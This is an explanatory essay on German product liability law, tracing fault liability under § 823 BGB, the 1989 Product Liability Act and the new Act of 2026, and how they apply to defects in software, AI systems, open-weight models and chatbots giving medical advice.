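# German product liability law and its application to software and AI

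## The two routes by which German law holds manufacturers liable

German product liability law determines when the manufacturer of an unsafe product must pay for the harm it causes. An injured person can take either of two routes, or both at once. The older route is fault liability under § 823 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch), from which the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, has developed the rules known as producer liability (Produzentenhaftung). The newer route is the Product Liability Act of 15 December 1989 (the 1989 Act), which implements a European directive and imposes liability regardless of fault. For products marketed from 9 December 2026, a new Product Liability Act (the new Act) replaces the 1989 Act and expressly covers software, including AI systems, while § 823 remains unchanged.

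Both routes matter most to people who have no contract with the manufacturer. A bystander has no contract with the manufacturer or the shop. A customer can turn to the shop, but the shop usually did nothing wrong and could not have seen a flaw inside a sealed product.

### § 823 and the closed factory

Under § 823(1), anyone who unlawfully and either intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must compensate for the damage. This general rule applies to cyclists as well as carmakers and does not mention products.

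Claimants must ordinarily prove every element of such a claim, including negligence. Proving negligence against a manufacturer is nearly hopeless because the victim of a bad batch does not know who was on shift, how the company cleaned its equipment or which tests it skipped, and the people who do know work for the manufacturer.

The Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem in the fowl-pest case of 26 November 1968 (VI ZR 212/66). In November 1963 the owner of a poultry farm had a vet vaccinate her hens against fowl pest. Within days the disease broke out, and more than 4,000 birds died. Tests found bacteria and still-active virus in the vaccine. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, since the vet had obtained the vaccine, and the court declined to extend contract law to cover her. Instead, it reversed the burden of proving fault under § 823. If a person uses an industrial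 product as intended and is harmed because it was defective when it left the factory, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault.

The reversal of the burden of proof applied only to negligence. The farmer still had to show that the vaccine was defective, that the defect arose within the manufacturer's sphere, and that it killed her hens. A manufacturer that can show it took all the care required is not liable under § 823, even if the product was clearly defective.

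### Four duties

What that care consists of, the courts have worked out case by case, and lawyers sort the results into four duties.

The duty of design concerns the plan of the product. If a car is designed with brakes too weak for its weight, every unit is dangerous, however well the factory builds it. The duty of manufacture concerns products that depart from a sound plan, such as the contaminated vaccine, or the reusable lemonade bottle that burst and injured a child in a case the Federal Court of Justice decided on 7 June 1988 (VI ZR 91/87). The court went further than the fowl-pest rule in that case, holding that a bottler must inspect its old bottles before refilling them and secure the results. A bottler that fails to do so may have to prove that the flaw was not yet there when the bottle left the plant.

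The duty of instruction requires manufacturers to warn about dangers that remain in a well-designed and well-made product, including dangers from foreseeable misuse. In a judgment of 12 November 1991 (VI ZR 7/91), the court applied this duty to sweetened children's tea. Infants had sucked the tea from feeding bottles for hours at a time, and it had rotted their teeth. A warning about such a danger has to be clear and prominent enough for parents to notice it and understand why it matters.

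These three duties are judged as of the moment of sale, which is when the fourth, the product-monitoring duty, begins. A manufacturer must watch how its product performs in use and react to dangers that nobody could have known about earlier. This requires following accident reports and the scientific literature in its field as well as collecting complaints. Two judgments of 17 March 1981 (VI ZR 191/79 and VI ZR 286/78) concerned fungicides for apple trees, to which the scab fungus had become resistant. The court held that manufacturers must watch for such changes even when the product itself stays the same. But it did not give claimants the full benefit of the fowl-pest rule for this duty. Claimants who allege that a later warning was missing must themselves prove that the manufacturer should have given one, based on what was known at the time. This is an important limit on the older route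 for software, where so much happens after sale.

### Accessories, repairs and what they mean for software

The Honda case of 9 December 1986 (VI ZR 65/86) clarified how far the monitoring duty reaches. A young man died on the motorway when his Honda motorcycle, fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, became unstable at speed. Honda had neither made nor sold the fairing, but the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's monitoring duty can extend to dangers that arise from combining its product with another company's. The duty is strongest for accessories that the product needs in order to work and for those that the manufacturer has itself made it possible to attach, for instance by providing holes or brackets. For other accessories in common use, the duty arises once there is a concrete reason for concern. The court also placed a monitoring duty on Honda's German distribution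 company, as the foreign manufacturer's local representative.

The programming interface is the software counterpart of the bracket. A company that opens its program to plug-ins, or runs a store for them, has invited users to combine the two. On the Honda reasoning, it should therefore watch for plug-ins that make the program dangerous, and warn users or block the plug-in when it finds one. Under § 823, the company is liable for its own failure to watch and react, not for every flaw in other people's code.

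A manufacturer's duty to monitor its products after sale does not always include a duty to repair them. In the care-beds case of 16 December 2008 (VI ZR 170/07), a statutory care-insurance fund had supplied electrically adjustable beds to people nursed at home. The beds turned out to carry risks of fire and of trapping the patient. The fund had them refitted and sued the manufacturer for the cost, but lost. The court reasoned that § 823 protects people's health and their other property, while contract law, with its shorter time limits, governs whether a buyer gets a usable product for its money. The manufacturer must do what is necessary to remove the danger, and a warning is often enough, if necessary with a call to stop using the product. Because the fund knew of the defects and was itself bound to provide its patients with safe beds, the manufacturer did not have to pay for the refit as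 well.

However, the court left open the possibility that a manufacturer must do more than warn users if a warning would not let them judge the danger, or if there is reason to think they will ignore it and put others at risk.

Applied to software, the judgment means that § 823 gives no general right to a free security update. A manufacturer can in principle tell users to disconnect the device instead. The exception fits software rather better than it fitted the beds, because many users never read security notices, a compromised car or heating system endangers people who never received one, and sending a finished update to one more device costs next to nothing. A court could well find that only an update is sufficient in such a case, though the care-beds judgment does not settle the point. The new Act separately makes manufacturers liable, under certain conditions, for harm caused by a missing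 safety update.

### The 1989 Act

The second route began with Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985, which required European Community member states to introduce liability without fault for defective products. According to its preamble, modern technical production carries risks that care cannot entirely remove, and liability without fault is the only adequate way to share them fairly. The manufacturer can insure against those risks and spread the cost over its prices, while a person harmed by a rare defective item can do neither. Germany passed its implementing Act late, in December 1989, and it took effect at the start of 1990.

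A claimant under the 1989 Act must prove a defect, a loss of a kind that the Act covers, and a causal link between them, but need not prove negligence. The Act differs in practice from the fowl-pest rule when a defective item leaves a well-run factory, because a manufacturer that proves it took care can escape liability under § 823 but not under the Act. The Act does not make manufacturers liable for all harm their products cause. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people may expect, so a sharp knife is not defective merely because it cuts its owner. The manufacturer also has several defences, including that science and technology could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale.

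"Manufacturer" covers the maker of the finished product, the maker of a component or raw material, and any company that puts its own name or brand on goods made by others. A business that imports the product into the European Economic Area is liable as if it had made it. If nobody can identify the manufacturer, each supplier is liable unless it names the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month. The new Act keeps these rules and extends liability to more businesses. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the federal government's bill for the new Act, liability belongs in principle with the manufacturer because it is usually best placed to avoid defects, but claims against companies outside the European Union are hard to enforce. The bill therefore adds the manufacturer's authorised representative, fulfilment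 companies that store and ship goods for others, and certain online marketplaces, each under its own conditions.

### What each route compensates

Claimants still use § 823 largely because the 1989 Act covers fewer losses. The Act did not provide for pain and suffering until August 2002. It still covers property damage only if the item is of a kind ordinarily meant for private use and the victim mainly used it that way. The poultry farmer in the 1968 case could not have recovered for her hens under either the 1989 Act or the new Act, because she kept them only for business.

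| Loss or limit | § 823 | 1989 Act | New Act (as in the bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | Yes | Yes | Yes, expressly including medically recognised harm to mental health |
| Private property | Yes | Yes, except the defective product itself | Yes, except the defective product itself |
| Business property | Yes | No | Only if the item also has a private use |
| Data | Partly; the extent is in dispute | Not as a separate kind of loss | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
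| 500-euro deductible | None | Yes, for property damage | None |
| 85-million-euro cap | None | Yes, for injuries from one product or from identical products with the same defect | None |
| Pure financial loss | Not under § 823(1) | No | No |

Pure financial loss is money lost without any injury or damage to property, such as a day's takings when a booking program stops working. § 823(1) protects only the rights it lists, which do not include a person's wealth as such. § 823(2) can cover pure financial loss, but only where the manufacturer has broken a statute meant to protect the claimant against that kind of loss.

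Damage to the defective product itself is a borderline case under § 823. In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on an industrial cleaning machine that was destroyed when its cheap float switch failed (VIII ZR 137/75). The court held that this was damage to the buyer's property, because the flaw had at first been confined to a small, separable part. Both Acts rule out claims for damage to the defective product itself.

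Data do not fit well into the older categories. The Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe held in 1995 that deleting data from somebody's storage medium damages that person's property, because it changes the physical state of the medium. This argument is weaker when the data are on a cloud company's server, because the victim does not own the server. § 1 of the bill avoids this problem by listing data separately, and § 14 lets the victim claim the money needed to restore them. The wording is stricter for data than for physical things. A laptop used for both work and leisure is covered, because the bill excludes only items used exclusively for professional purposes. Files used for both, as a freelancer's may be, seem to be excluded, because § 1 covers only data "not used for professional purposes", without the word "exclusively".

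§ 21(2) of the bill does not affect liability under other provisions. Businesses with damaged machines or lost commercial data will still have to rely on § 823 or on their contracts. Companies in general will have to do the same, because the new Act compensates only natural persons.

### From draft to statute

Germany had to transpose Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 Directive, into national law by 9 December 2026. The Federal Ministry of Justice published its draft of the reform on 11 September 2025, as Gleiss Lutz's *Product liability reloaded* records, and the Cabinet adopted the bill on 17 December, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

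The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber in which the governments of the federal states sit, gave its opinion on 30 January 2026. It accepted that the directive made most of the extra burden on business unavoidable and called much of the reform sensible, but it wanted several changes. One would have stated that tradespeople who merely install, maintain or repair a product do not become its manufacturer. Others would have barred parties from using disclosure to search for irrelevant facts and required them to describe the evidence they want as precisely as they reasonably can. The chamber also thought that the government had badly underestimated the work for the courts by assuming in the bill that parties would request disclosure in only a tenth of cases and that each request would take a court half an hour on average.

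The government sent the bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 25 February 2026 as printed paper 21/4297, and the first reading followed on 4 March (A&O Shearman, *Germany*). Before the final vote, the legal affairs committee added a report and a recommendation (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The statute may therefore differ from the bill in places, and the section numbers given here for the new Act are those of the bill. The Bundestag passed the Act on 8 October, and it was promulgated in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Every Act that the Bundestag passes goes to the Bundesrat before promulgation, so the Bundesrat did not stop it.

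Under § 23 of the bill, the 1989 Act continues to govern any product placed on the market or put into service on or before 8 December 2026, regardless of when the accident happens. Two identical machines can therefore come under different Acts if one reached its first buyer a week before the other. Claims under the 1989 Act lapse ten years after the manufacturer put the product on the market, unless the victim has already gone to court, so German courts will be applying it to new accidents until December 2036.

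## How a defect is established and when an undiscoverable one is excused

Courts applying § 3 of the 1989 Act consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product lacked the safety that people may expect, particularly how the manufacturer presented the product, what use it had to reckon with, and when it placed the product on the market. Advertising counts as presentation, so a company has to provide a higher level of safety if it sells a driver-assistance system under a name suggesting that the car drives itself. The date protects manufacturers from being judged in hindsight, and under § 3(2) a product is not defective merely because somebody later marketed a better one.

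The new Act keeps this test but lengthens the list of circumstances to consider. § 7 of the federal government's bill adds, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after sale, the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, cybersecurity requirements and the particular needs of the people it is meant for. A product is also defective if it lacks the safety the law requires.

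### Three kinds of defect

Claimants have to prove the defect, and what they must prove depends on its kind. Lawyers distinguish design, manufacturing and instruction defects, which each match a duty under § 823. The Federal Court of Justice pointed out in its airbag judgment of 16 June 2009 (VI ZR 107/08) that the legislature did not intend the 1989 Act to change the older concept of a defect.

Manufacturing defects are the easiest to judge because a court can compare the product with its intended design. For a design defect, the court has to decide how safe the design should have been, and the airbag judgment is the leading German authority on how to do that.

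### The airbag case

On 24 April 2003, two side airbags went off in a BMW 330 D that had not hit anything. The driver said this happened as the car went through a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge. He claimed that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and caused a later stroke.

The Higher Regional Court in Jena dismissed the claim. It found no manufacturing defect, because hard knocks to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash and the airbags had responded as designed. It found no design defect either. An expert had described ways to prevent such misfires, but the court considered them elaborate, expensive and beyond the state of the art.

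The Federal Court of Justice set this decision aside. It held that a manufacturer must build in every safety measure that is both necessary and reasonable. Whether a measure is necessary depends on what the latest science and technology make possible when the product goes on the market. Industry practice is not decisive, because a whole industry can lag behind. But a manufacturer need not adopt a safer design that is still being planned or tested and is not yet ready for series production.

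Whether a measure is reasonable depends above all on the size of the danger. Manufacturers must do more to prevent deaths and serious injuries than to prevent scratched paintwork. The court also considers production costs, consumer habits, the sales prospects of the altered product and the cost-benefit ratio. It referred here to the American risk-utility test.

When no safer design is available, a court must weigh the nature, extent and probability of the harm against the product's benefits and decide whether the manufacturer may sell it at all. If the sale is allowed, the manufacturer must warn users of dangers they do not already know about, so that they can decide whether to accept the risk. Where health is at stake, a serious suspicion of danger is enough to require a warning.

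The expert suggested, among other measures, fitting ultrasonic sensors around the car to confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired. The Jena court had accepted that such measures were technically possible but denied that they were part of the state of the art. The Federal Court of Justice found this contradictory and sent the case back for findings on feasibility and cost and, if no safer design was feasible, on whether BMW should have sold the car with these airbags at all. It did not rule that the airbags were defective.

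Proof of a design defect depends heavily on whether there was a safer alternative, and an accident alone is not enough. On 1 August 2023 (VI ZR 82/22), the Federal Court of Justice found no design defect in a hip prosthesis whose ceramic inlay had broken. When the prosthesis went on the market, there was no reliable scientific evidence that another material would have broken less often, according to FGvW's *Product liability German Federal Court of Justice on burden of proof requirements*, a law firm's account of the case.

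### Negligence under another name?

The test for a defect looks much like the test for negligence. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, objects in *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) that both involve the same considerations, namely the cost of precautions and the amount and probability of harm. Lawyers have long argued about whether the 1985 Directive allows courts to weigh risks against benefits or makes them look at safety alone, as Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues note in their comparison of several member states.

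The airbag judgment largely supports this for design defects. The Federal Court of Justice said explicitly that the safety expected under § 3 follows the same objective standards as a manufacturer's duties under § 823. A claimant who cannot show that BMW should have designed the airbags differently will lose under either statute.

The objection is much weaker for importers and own-brand sellers, who are liable under the 1989 Act even if they had no part in the design and no means of checking it. It is also much weaker for manufacturing defects, where the two routes differ completely, as the case of a girl injured by a bottle of mineral water showed.

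In June 1990 a nine-year-old fetched two bottles from her parents' cellar, and one exploded. Splinters entered her left eye and reduced its sight to 60 per cent. The bottler refilled about 15,000 returnable bottles an hour. Staff inspected them by eye at several points, a machine shone light through the base and mouth of each, and a pressure chamber tested them at 5 bar, a third more than a filled bottle had to withstand. The lower court concluded that this bottle had a hairline crack which no available method could have reliably detected.

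The Federal Court of Justice (1995) nevertheless held the bottler liable under the 1989 Act for the girl's financial losses (VI ZR 158/94). It reasoned that consumers expect bottles without cracks and are entitled to do so even if nobody can find every crack. The court sent the claim for pain and suffering, which at that time could rest only on § 823, back to the lower court to examine whether the inspections had been good enough. The judges doubted that they had been, since some inspectors had to check four bottles a second. But if the crack was invisible and the pressure test adequate, the bottler would owe nothing for the girl's pain and suffering.

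### The development-risk defence

The bottler had also relied on § 1(2) no. 5 of the 1989 Act, the development-risk defence. This defence frees a manufacturer from liability if the state of science and technology did not allow the defect to be discovered when the product went on the market. It matters only once the claimant has established a defect, and the manufacturer must then prove that its conditions are met.

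In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) (C-300/95), the European Court of Justice explained what knowledge counts for the defence. The British statute referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in that way. But it also said that a manufacturer relying on the defence must show that even the most advanced knowledge, in any industry, would not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew or could have known.

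The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time, but left the details to later cases. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had contrasted a study in a leading English-language journal with one that a scholar in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal. For AI, a public paper on a failure of a widely used type of model would clearly count as accessible, but a competitor's confidential test report probably would not.

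The airbag judgment also settled that the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the general risk that comes with the chosen design, not the particular fault that caused the accident. BMW had received a research report on airbag malfunctions only in August 2000, after the car was on the road. But in May 1999 it had recalled an earlier version of the model and changed the control software to stop its side airbags misfiring. The accident car had a newer system with software altered yet again, and the Jena court accepted that BMW could believe the problem solved. The Federal Court of Justice did not accept this as an excuse, because BMW already knew of the general risk, even if it mistakenly believed it had removed it. The court repeated this test in a judgment of 5 February 2013, which Burckhardt (2013) discusses in *Kommentar zum BGH-Urteil vom 05.02.2013*.

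The court decided the mineral-water case on the same distinction. Bottlers had long known that pressurised glass bottles can burst, even though they could not tell which bottle would be next. The court added that the defence does not apply to manufacturing defects. In 2009 it held that the defence covers missing warnings, since nobody can warn of a danger that scientists have not yet discovered.

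These rulings leave very little of the defence. In a written opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee in April 2026, Wagner reported that no manufacturer was known to have used it successfully in 40 years. This is partly because courts judge whether a product is defective as of the date it was put on the market. A design is not defective for lacking safety technology that did not exist then, so in such cases the manufacturer usually wins without needing the defence.

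German law excludes the defence in two fields. A manufacturer cannot use it if the harm comes from an approved product containing genetically modified organisms (§ 37 of the Genetic Engineering Act). *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* notes that licensed medicines have a separate strict-liability regime without the defence. A drug company can therefore be liable for a side effect that no trial could have revealed.

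### Human drivers, rival systems and the whole fleet

Most defects in AI systems will be design defects, because every copy of a program is normally identical. If one car's software fails to detect a cyclist, the same software in another car would also fail in the same conditions. The defect is one of design even if the developers never intended the behaviour. BMW did not intend its airbags to fire at potholes, but the courts still treated the misfire as a question of design. The strict mineral-water rule therefore rarely helps people harmed by AI, except where, for example, a copy was corrupted during installation.

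Courts must still decide how safe an AI system has to be. One obvious benchmark is a careful human, since a pedestrian may well feel entitled not to be run over in a situation that any attentive driver would have handled. In *Robot Liability*, Wagner rejects this comparison because algorithms outperform people in many ways and the accidents they still cause differ from those that people cannot avoid. Comparing algorithms with each other avoids that problem, but then only products running the best algorithm would meet the standard.

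Suppose that human drivers cause 100 serious accidents over a certain distance, that a driving system causes 20 over the same distance, and that a careful human would have avoided 12 of those 20. A court that compares the system with a careful human in each accident will find it defective 12 times, even though it causes 80 fewer accidents than human drivers. Suppose also that a rival system causes only 10 accidents. If every system must match the safest one, the first system's manufacturer is liable for all 20 of its accidents, while the rival's manufacturer is liable for none of its 10.

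Wagner, Ruth Janal and the American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld have each proposed judging a system by its average performance instead of its individual failures. This suits software because changing the design changes the behaviour of the whole fleet. But the test still needs a benchmark, and if the fleet only has to beat human drivers, none of the 20 victims in the example receives compensation. An average can also hide a serious weakness, because a system that is superb on motorways might be bad at recognising people in wheelchairs.

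The airbag judgment suggests applying two tests in order instead of choosing one. The Federal Court of Justice did not excuse BMW merely because airbags save many more people than they injure. It first asked whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost. Only if none was would the overall benefits decide whether BMW could sell the car. In the wheelchair example, a good average safety record would therefore not excuse a failure that the manufacturer could have fixed with a known method. The comparison with human drivers matters at the second step, because a system that is more dangerous than the people it replaces will rarely have benefits that justify selling it.

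Under this approach, a competitor's system can serve as evidence. If its cars reliably recognise wheelchairs, a solution evidently exists, but not every other manufacturer could necessarily have used it. The court required solutions established in the knowledge of the relevant experts, and a competitor's secret model may not be one. Similarly, under § 8(3) of the Bundesregierung's bill, a better product does not in itself make another one defective, even if the better product was already on the market. Wagner's worry that only the best algorithm would meet the standard is therefore less pressing in German law than it first appears, though a company whose rivals have all solved a problem will find it hard to explain why it has not.

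Victims can also rely on a fleet's record. For medical devices in the higher risk classes, a significant number of malfunctions can be enough to establish a defect, according to reuschlaw's *The German Federal Court of Justice has ruled on product defects*. The rule comes from a 2015 European Court of Justice judgment on pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, whose patients cannot safely wait to find out whether their own device will fail. Courts might extend it to driving software, which can be just as deadly and is the same in every car, but they have less reason to extend it to a program that recommends films.

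### Is unpredictability a known danger?

Developers of AI systems often know that a model will sometimes behave unpredictably. If such a system injures someone and the claimant proves a defect, can the manufacturer still argue that nobody could have discovered it?

Under the reasoning in the airbag case, a producer is excused only if the general risk of the design was undiscoverable, even if nobody foresaw the particular failure. The risk that a machine-learning model will react badly to an unfamiliar situation is very well known. BMW could not rely on its belief that the new software had solved the problem, and an AI developer that wrongly believed training had removed a known fault would be in the same position.

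Manufacturers can reasonably reply that BMW knew of a specific risk, that side airbags with electronic sensors could fire without a crash, and could test for it and warn about it. A developer who knows only that a model "may behave unpredictably" has much less to test for or warn about. If such general knowledge were enough to exclude the defence, it would be unavailable for practically all AI, yet § 9(1) no. 3 of the federal government's bill keeps the defence without an exception for AI.

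The sounder test is probably whether the type of failure could have been discovered. Researchers have known for years that image-recognition systems can misread a road sign with a few stickers on it, so a carmaker could not call that danger undiscoverable, even if nobody had ever seen that arrangement of stickers. The defence is more likely to cover a type of failure that no one had described and no available test would have exposed. German courts have not yet decided where the limit lies for AI, and the outcome will depend largely on how broadly they describe the risk.

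Removing the defence would avoid the problem. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended that manufacturers of new digital technologies should not have the defence while they still control updates, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The 2024 directive lets member states exclude the defence for particular categories of product if this serves the public interest, so Germany could have tried to exclude it for AI.

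Wagner advised against using this option. He told the committee that the defence had left no significant gaps in liability, and that if the legislature wanted to abolish it, it should do so for all products, which the directive forbids. Neither argument is decisive for AI. No manufacturer used the defence successfully in 40 years, but most products in that period had failures that engineers could analyse, and if manufacturers never win with the defence, they would lose little by giving it up. Wagner himself explains that genetically modified products are an exception because their risks are especially hard to foresee, which is also true of some AI systems.

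Still, defeating the defence helps only claimants who can prove a defect. A product with a known danger is not defective if the manufacturer has no reasonable way to remove the danger and warns of it properly, and if the product's benefits justify the risk. Anyone injured by such a product has no claim under the 1989 Act. The Federal Court of Justice justified this partly by the user's freedom to decide whether to accept the danger, a freedom that a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car does not have.

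## Whether software counts as a product

The 1989 Act applies only to products, which § 2 defines as electricity and movable things, including those built into something else. German lawyers usually interpret "thing" (Sache) according to § 90 of the Civil Code, under which only physical objects are things. A program is hard to fit into this definition because it can exist in many identical copies, on discs, in memory chips or on a server abroad. Lawyers argued for more than thirty years about whether software was a product, and their answers often depended on how the user received the program.

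| How the user gets the software | 1989 Act | New Act (as in the bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Built into a machine | The machine is a product; whether the software is one too is in dispute | Covered |
| On a disc or other carrier | Covered, on the prevailing view | Covered |
| By download | In dispute | Covered |
| Over the internet, without receiving a copy | Most doubtful | Covered |
| Written to order for one customer | In dispute, partly because it resembles a service | Covered |

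Software built into a machine is the easiest case, because faulty code makes the machine defective just as a weak bolt would. In the airbag case, the court did not have to decide whether BMW's control software was itself a product. That question arises if the victim sues the software supplier instead of the carmaker, because the 1989 Act makes a component's manufacturer liable only if the component is itself a product.

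Software written for one customer raises a separate doubt. Tailoring code to a customer's business looks like a service, and the preamble to the 1985 Directive refers to industrially produced goods. But § 2 contains no such limit, and a machine built to order for a single factory is certainly a product.

### Is a program a thing?

The Federal Court of Justice has often dealt with software in contract cases. On 4 November 1987 (VIII ZR 314/86), it applied the rules on defective goods to standard software "at least" by analogy, which left open whether the program was a thing. Two years later (VIII ZR 325/88), it applied sales law even though the seller had copied the program directly onto the buyer's hard disk. It went furthest on 15 November 2006 (XII ZR 120/04), in a case about software that customers used over the internet on the provider's server. The court classified the contract mainly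 as a lease, which under German law requires a thing. It reasoned that a program must be physically stored somewhere to run, and that the kind of storage makes no difference. It compared software to a book, which is a thing even though people buy it for its content.

In 1993, Michael König argued in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a leading law journal, that programs are things. Claus Müller-Hengstenberg replied there a year later with "Computer software is not a thing". His side of the debate held that a program is an intellectual achievement and the disc only transports it. Helmut Redeker later took up the comparison with books, asking who owns Goethe's *Werther*, since a person who buys a copy owns the paper but not the novel.

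The contract cases support strict liability less than they seem to, because a court faced with a software contract has to apply some set of rules and can choose the closest. Under § 2, by contrast, a court has to decide whether the manufacturer is strictly liable at all, and German courts have traditionally left extensions of strict liability to the legislature.

The 1989 Act's reference to electricity did not settle whether software is a product. In the 1890s the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that tapping a power line was not theft because electricity is not a thing, so the legislature had to create a separate offence. Opponents of including software conclude that the legislature names intangible products when it wants to cover them, and in 1989 it named only electricity. Supporters reply that the legislature was evidently concerned with danger, not physical form. In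 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held a grid operator liable under the Act for a surge that had damaged household appliances (VI ZR 144/13), and faulty downloaded software can damage the same appliances.

The most persuasive argument is that software is equally dangerous however it is delivered. A faulty heating controller can overheat a boiler whether the installer loaded its program from a memory stick or over a network. Wagner argued in *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (2017) that the means of delivery should not matter. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid strict liability by replacing discs with downloads.

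§ 90 may also be the wrong starting point. The 1989 Act implements the 1985 Directive, so the European meaning of "product" is decisive, and the Directive's English text uses the broader word "movables". In November 1988 the European Commission told Gijs de Vries, a member of the European Parliament, that the Directive applied to software just as it applied to handicraft and artistic products. This answer also supports treating custom software as a product. But the Commission gave little reasoning beyond quoting the definition, and its opinion does not bind the courts.

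Neither the Federal Court of Justice nor the European Court of Justice ever decided whether standalone software is a product under the 1985 Directive. The European court came closest in September 2021, when it held in *The Software Incubator* (C-410/19) that supplying a download with a permanent licence can be a "sale of goods". But that case concerned a commercial agent's compensation, not an injury.

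### The horseradish case

Opponents also argued that software is information or a service. The European Court of Justice addressed both categories in its KRONE judgment of 10 June 2021 (C-65/20), although the case did not involve software. An Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, which mistakenly advised readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

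The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service, which the 1985 Directive did not cover, and was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. Claims based on fault under national law remained possible.

KRONE leaves room for treating software as a product. A program that overheats a boiler causes harm by running, whereas the column caused harm only because a reader followed it. A chatbot that recommends applying horseradish for three hours is harder to classify. Its advice also does harm only if a reader follows it, which suggests that the 1989 Act does not cover it. However, the program itself produced the mistake, rather than a columnist.

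### What the new Act covers

§ 2 of the German government's bill lists software as a product alongside movable things and electricity. According to the explanatory notes, this applies whether the program is stored on a device or accessed through a cloud service. The notes count operating systems, apps and AI systems as software, but the bill deliberately leaves the term undefined so that it can include future technology. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Act as passed also covers apps, cloud services and AI systems.

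Custom software is not exempt. A business can be the manufacturer of a program it never sells, because the bill also covers products that a manufacturer makes for its own use and first uses in the course of business. If a hospital writes its own program for sorting emergency patients and a defect in the program injures a patient, the patient can claim against the hospital as the manufacturer.

The older dispute over whether software is a "thing" still matters for programs on the market before 9 December 2026. According to the notes, updating such a program does not bring it under the new Act unless the change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Courts may therefore still have to decide whether an app from 2024 is a "thing" after years of ordinary updates.

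### Source code and open-source software

The new Act does not cover information, which according to the notes includes the content of media files and e-books. The notes also exclude "pure source code", the text that programmers write. This makes sense for a listing in a textbook, which cannot injure anyone until someone turns it into a working program. But computers can run programs in some languages directly from the source text, so the boundary should depend on whether the developer supplied the code to be run or only to be read, rather than on the type of file.

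Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer creates or supplies it outside a business activity. Users must be able to see the source code and freely use, change and share the program. Non-profit organisations generally count as acting outside a business activity. A developer does not if it charges a price, or if it collects personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

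The exemption protects the open-source developer but not a company that builds the program into a commercial product. Suppose the maker of a care robot uses an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. A defect in the model causes the robot to misinterpret a patient's instruction and injure the patient. Under § 4 of the bill, the robot's maker is liable even though it neither trained nor paid for the model.

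Whether the patient can also sue the model's developer depends on who released the model and on what terms. A group of volunteers that publishes everything under a free licence would probably be exempt. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service probably would not, since the bill expressly allows free supply to count as a business activity. Some open-weight licences prohibit certain uses or require very large companies to ask for permission, so models released under them may not be "free and open-source" under the bill.

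Once the model is in the robot, a commercial developer would gain little by arguing that a file of weights is a list of numbers and therefore information. § 4 defines a component as any physical or intangible item built into a product or connected to it, and according to the notes, a component's maker can be liable even if the component is not itself a product. The developer has a better defence under § 9(3), which excludes its liability if the defect results from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions. This could apply if the model worked properly but the robot's maker failed to limit the force of the arm.

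### Services a product depends on

Services as such are still not products, but the new Act treats a digital service as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without that service. Examples in the notes include traffic data for a navigation system, a voice assistant that controls other devices, and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. Ordinary internet access does not count unless the product relies on it and becomes unsafe when the connection drops.

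The government gives the example of a self-driving car that hits another car because its navigation service suddenly fails. The carmaker and the service provider are both liable to the other driver if the service was defective and the carmaker connected it to the car or agreed to the connection.

The carmaker's agreement is decisive here. Merely providing a technical connection, recommending brands or not prohibiting a service is not enough. If the owner connects a service without the carmaker's agreement, § 4 makes neither company liable for the service's failure. The service's provider is not liable under § 2 either, because a pure service is not a product. The victim may then have to rely on the monitoring duty from the Honda case.

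### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Wagner (2026), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, concludes that the new Act would not apply if a chatbot gave the horseradish advice and injured a user, even if the advice was grossly wrong. He concedes that the distinction between products and services in KRONE has become shaky now that the directive covers some services, but under the directive's preamble, information is still not a product. He also considers the concept of a defect unsuitable for balancing freedom of information against people's reputation and privacy.

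That last concern has little to do with the horseradish case. As Wagner himself points out, product liability does not protect general personality rights, so nobody could sue under the new Act over a defamatory answer. The conflict here is between freedom of information and a user's health.

His reading of the preamble is also open to doubt. The preamble excludes the content of digital files, but it lists AI systems as software and describes software as capable of causing damage through its execution. A chatbot calculates each answer rather than displaying a finished file, and a wrong answer may result from poor training or a missing safety check. If everything that appears on a screen were mere information, the manufacturer of an app that miscalculates a diabetic's insulin dose would also escape strict liability. It is hard to believe that the legislature meant to exclude such an app when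 it included standalone apps.

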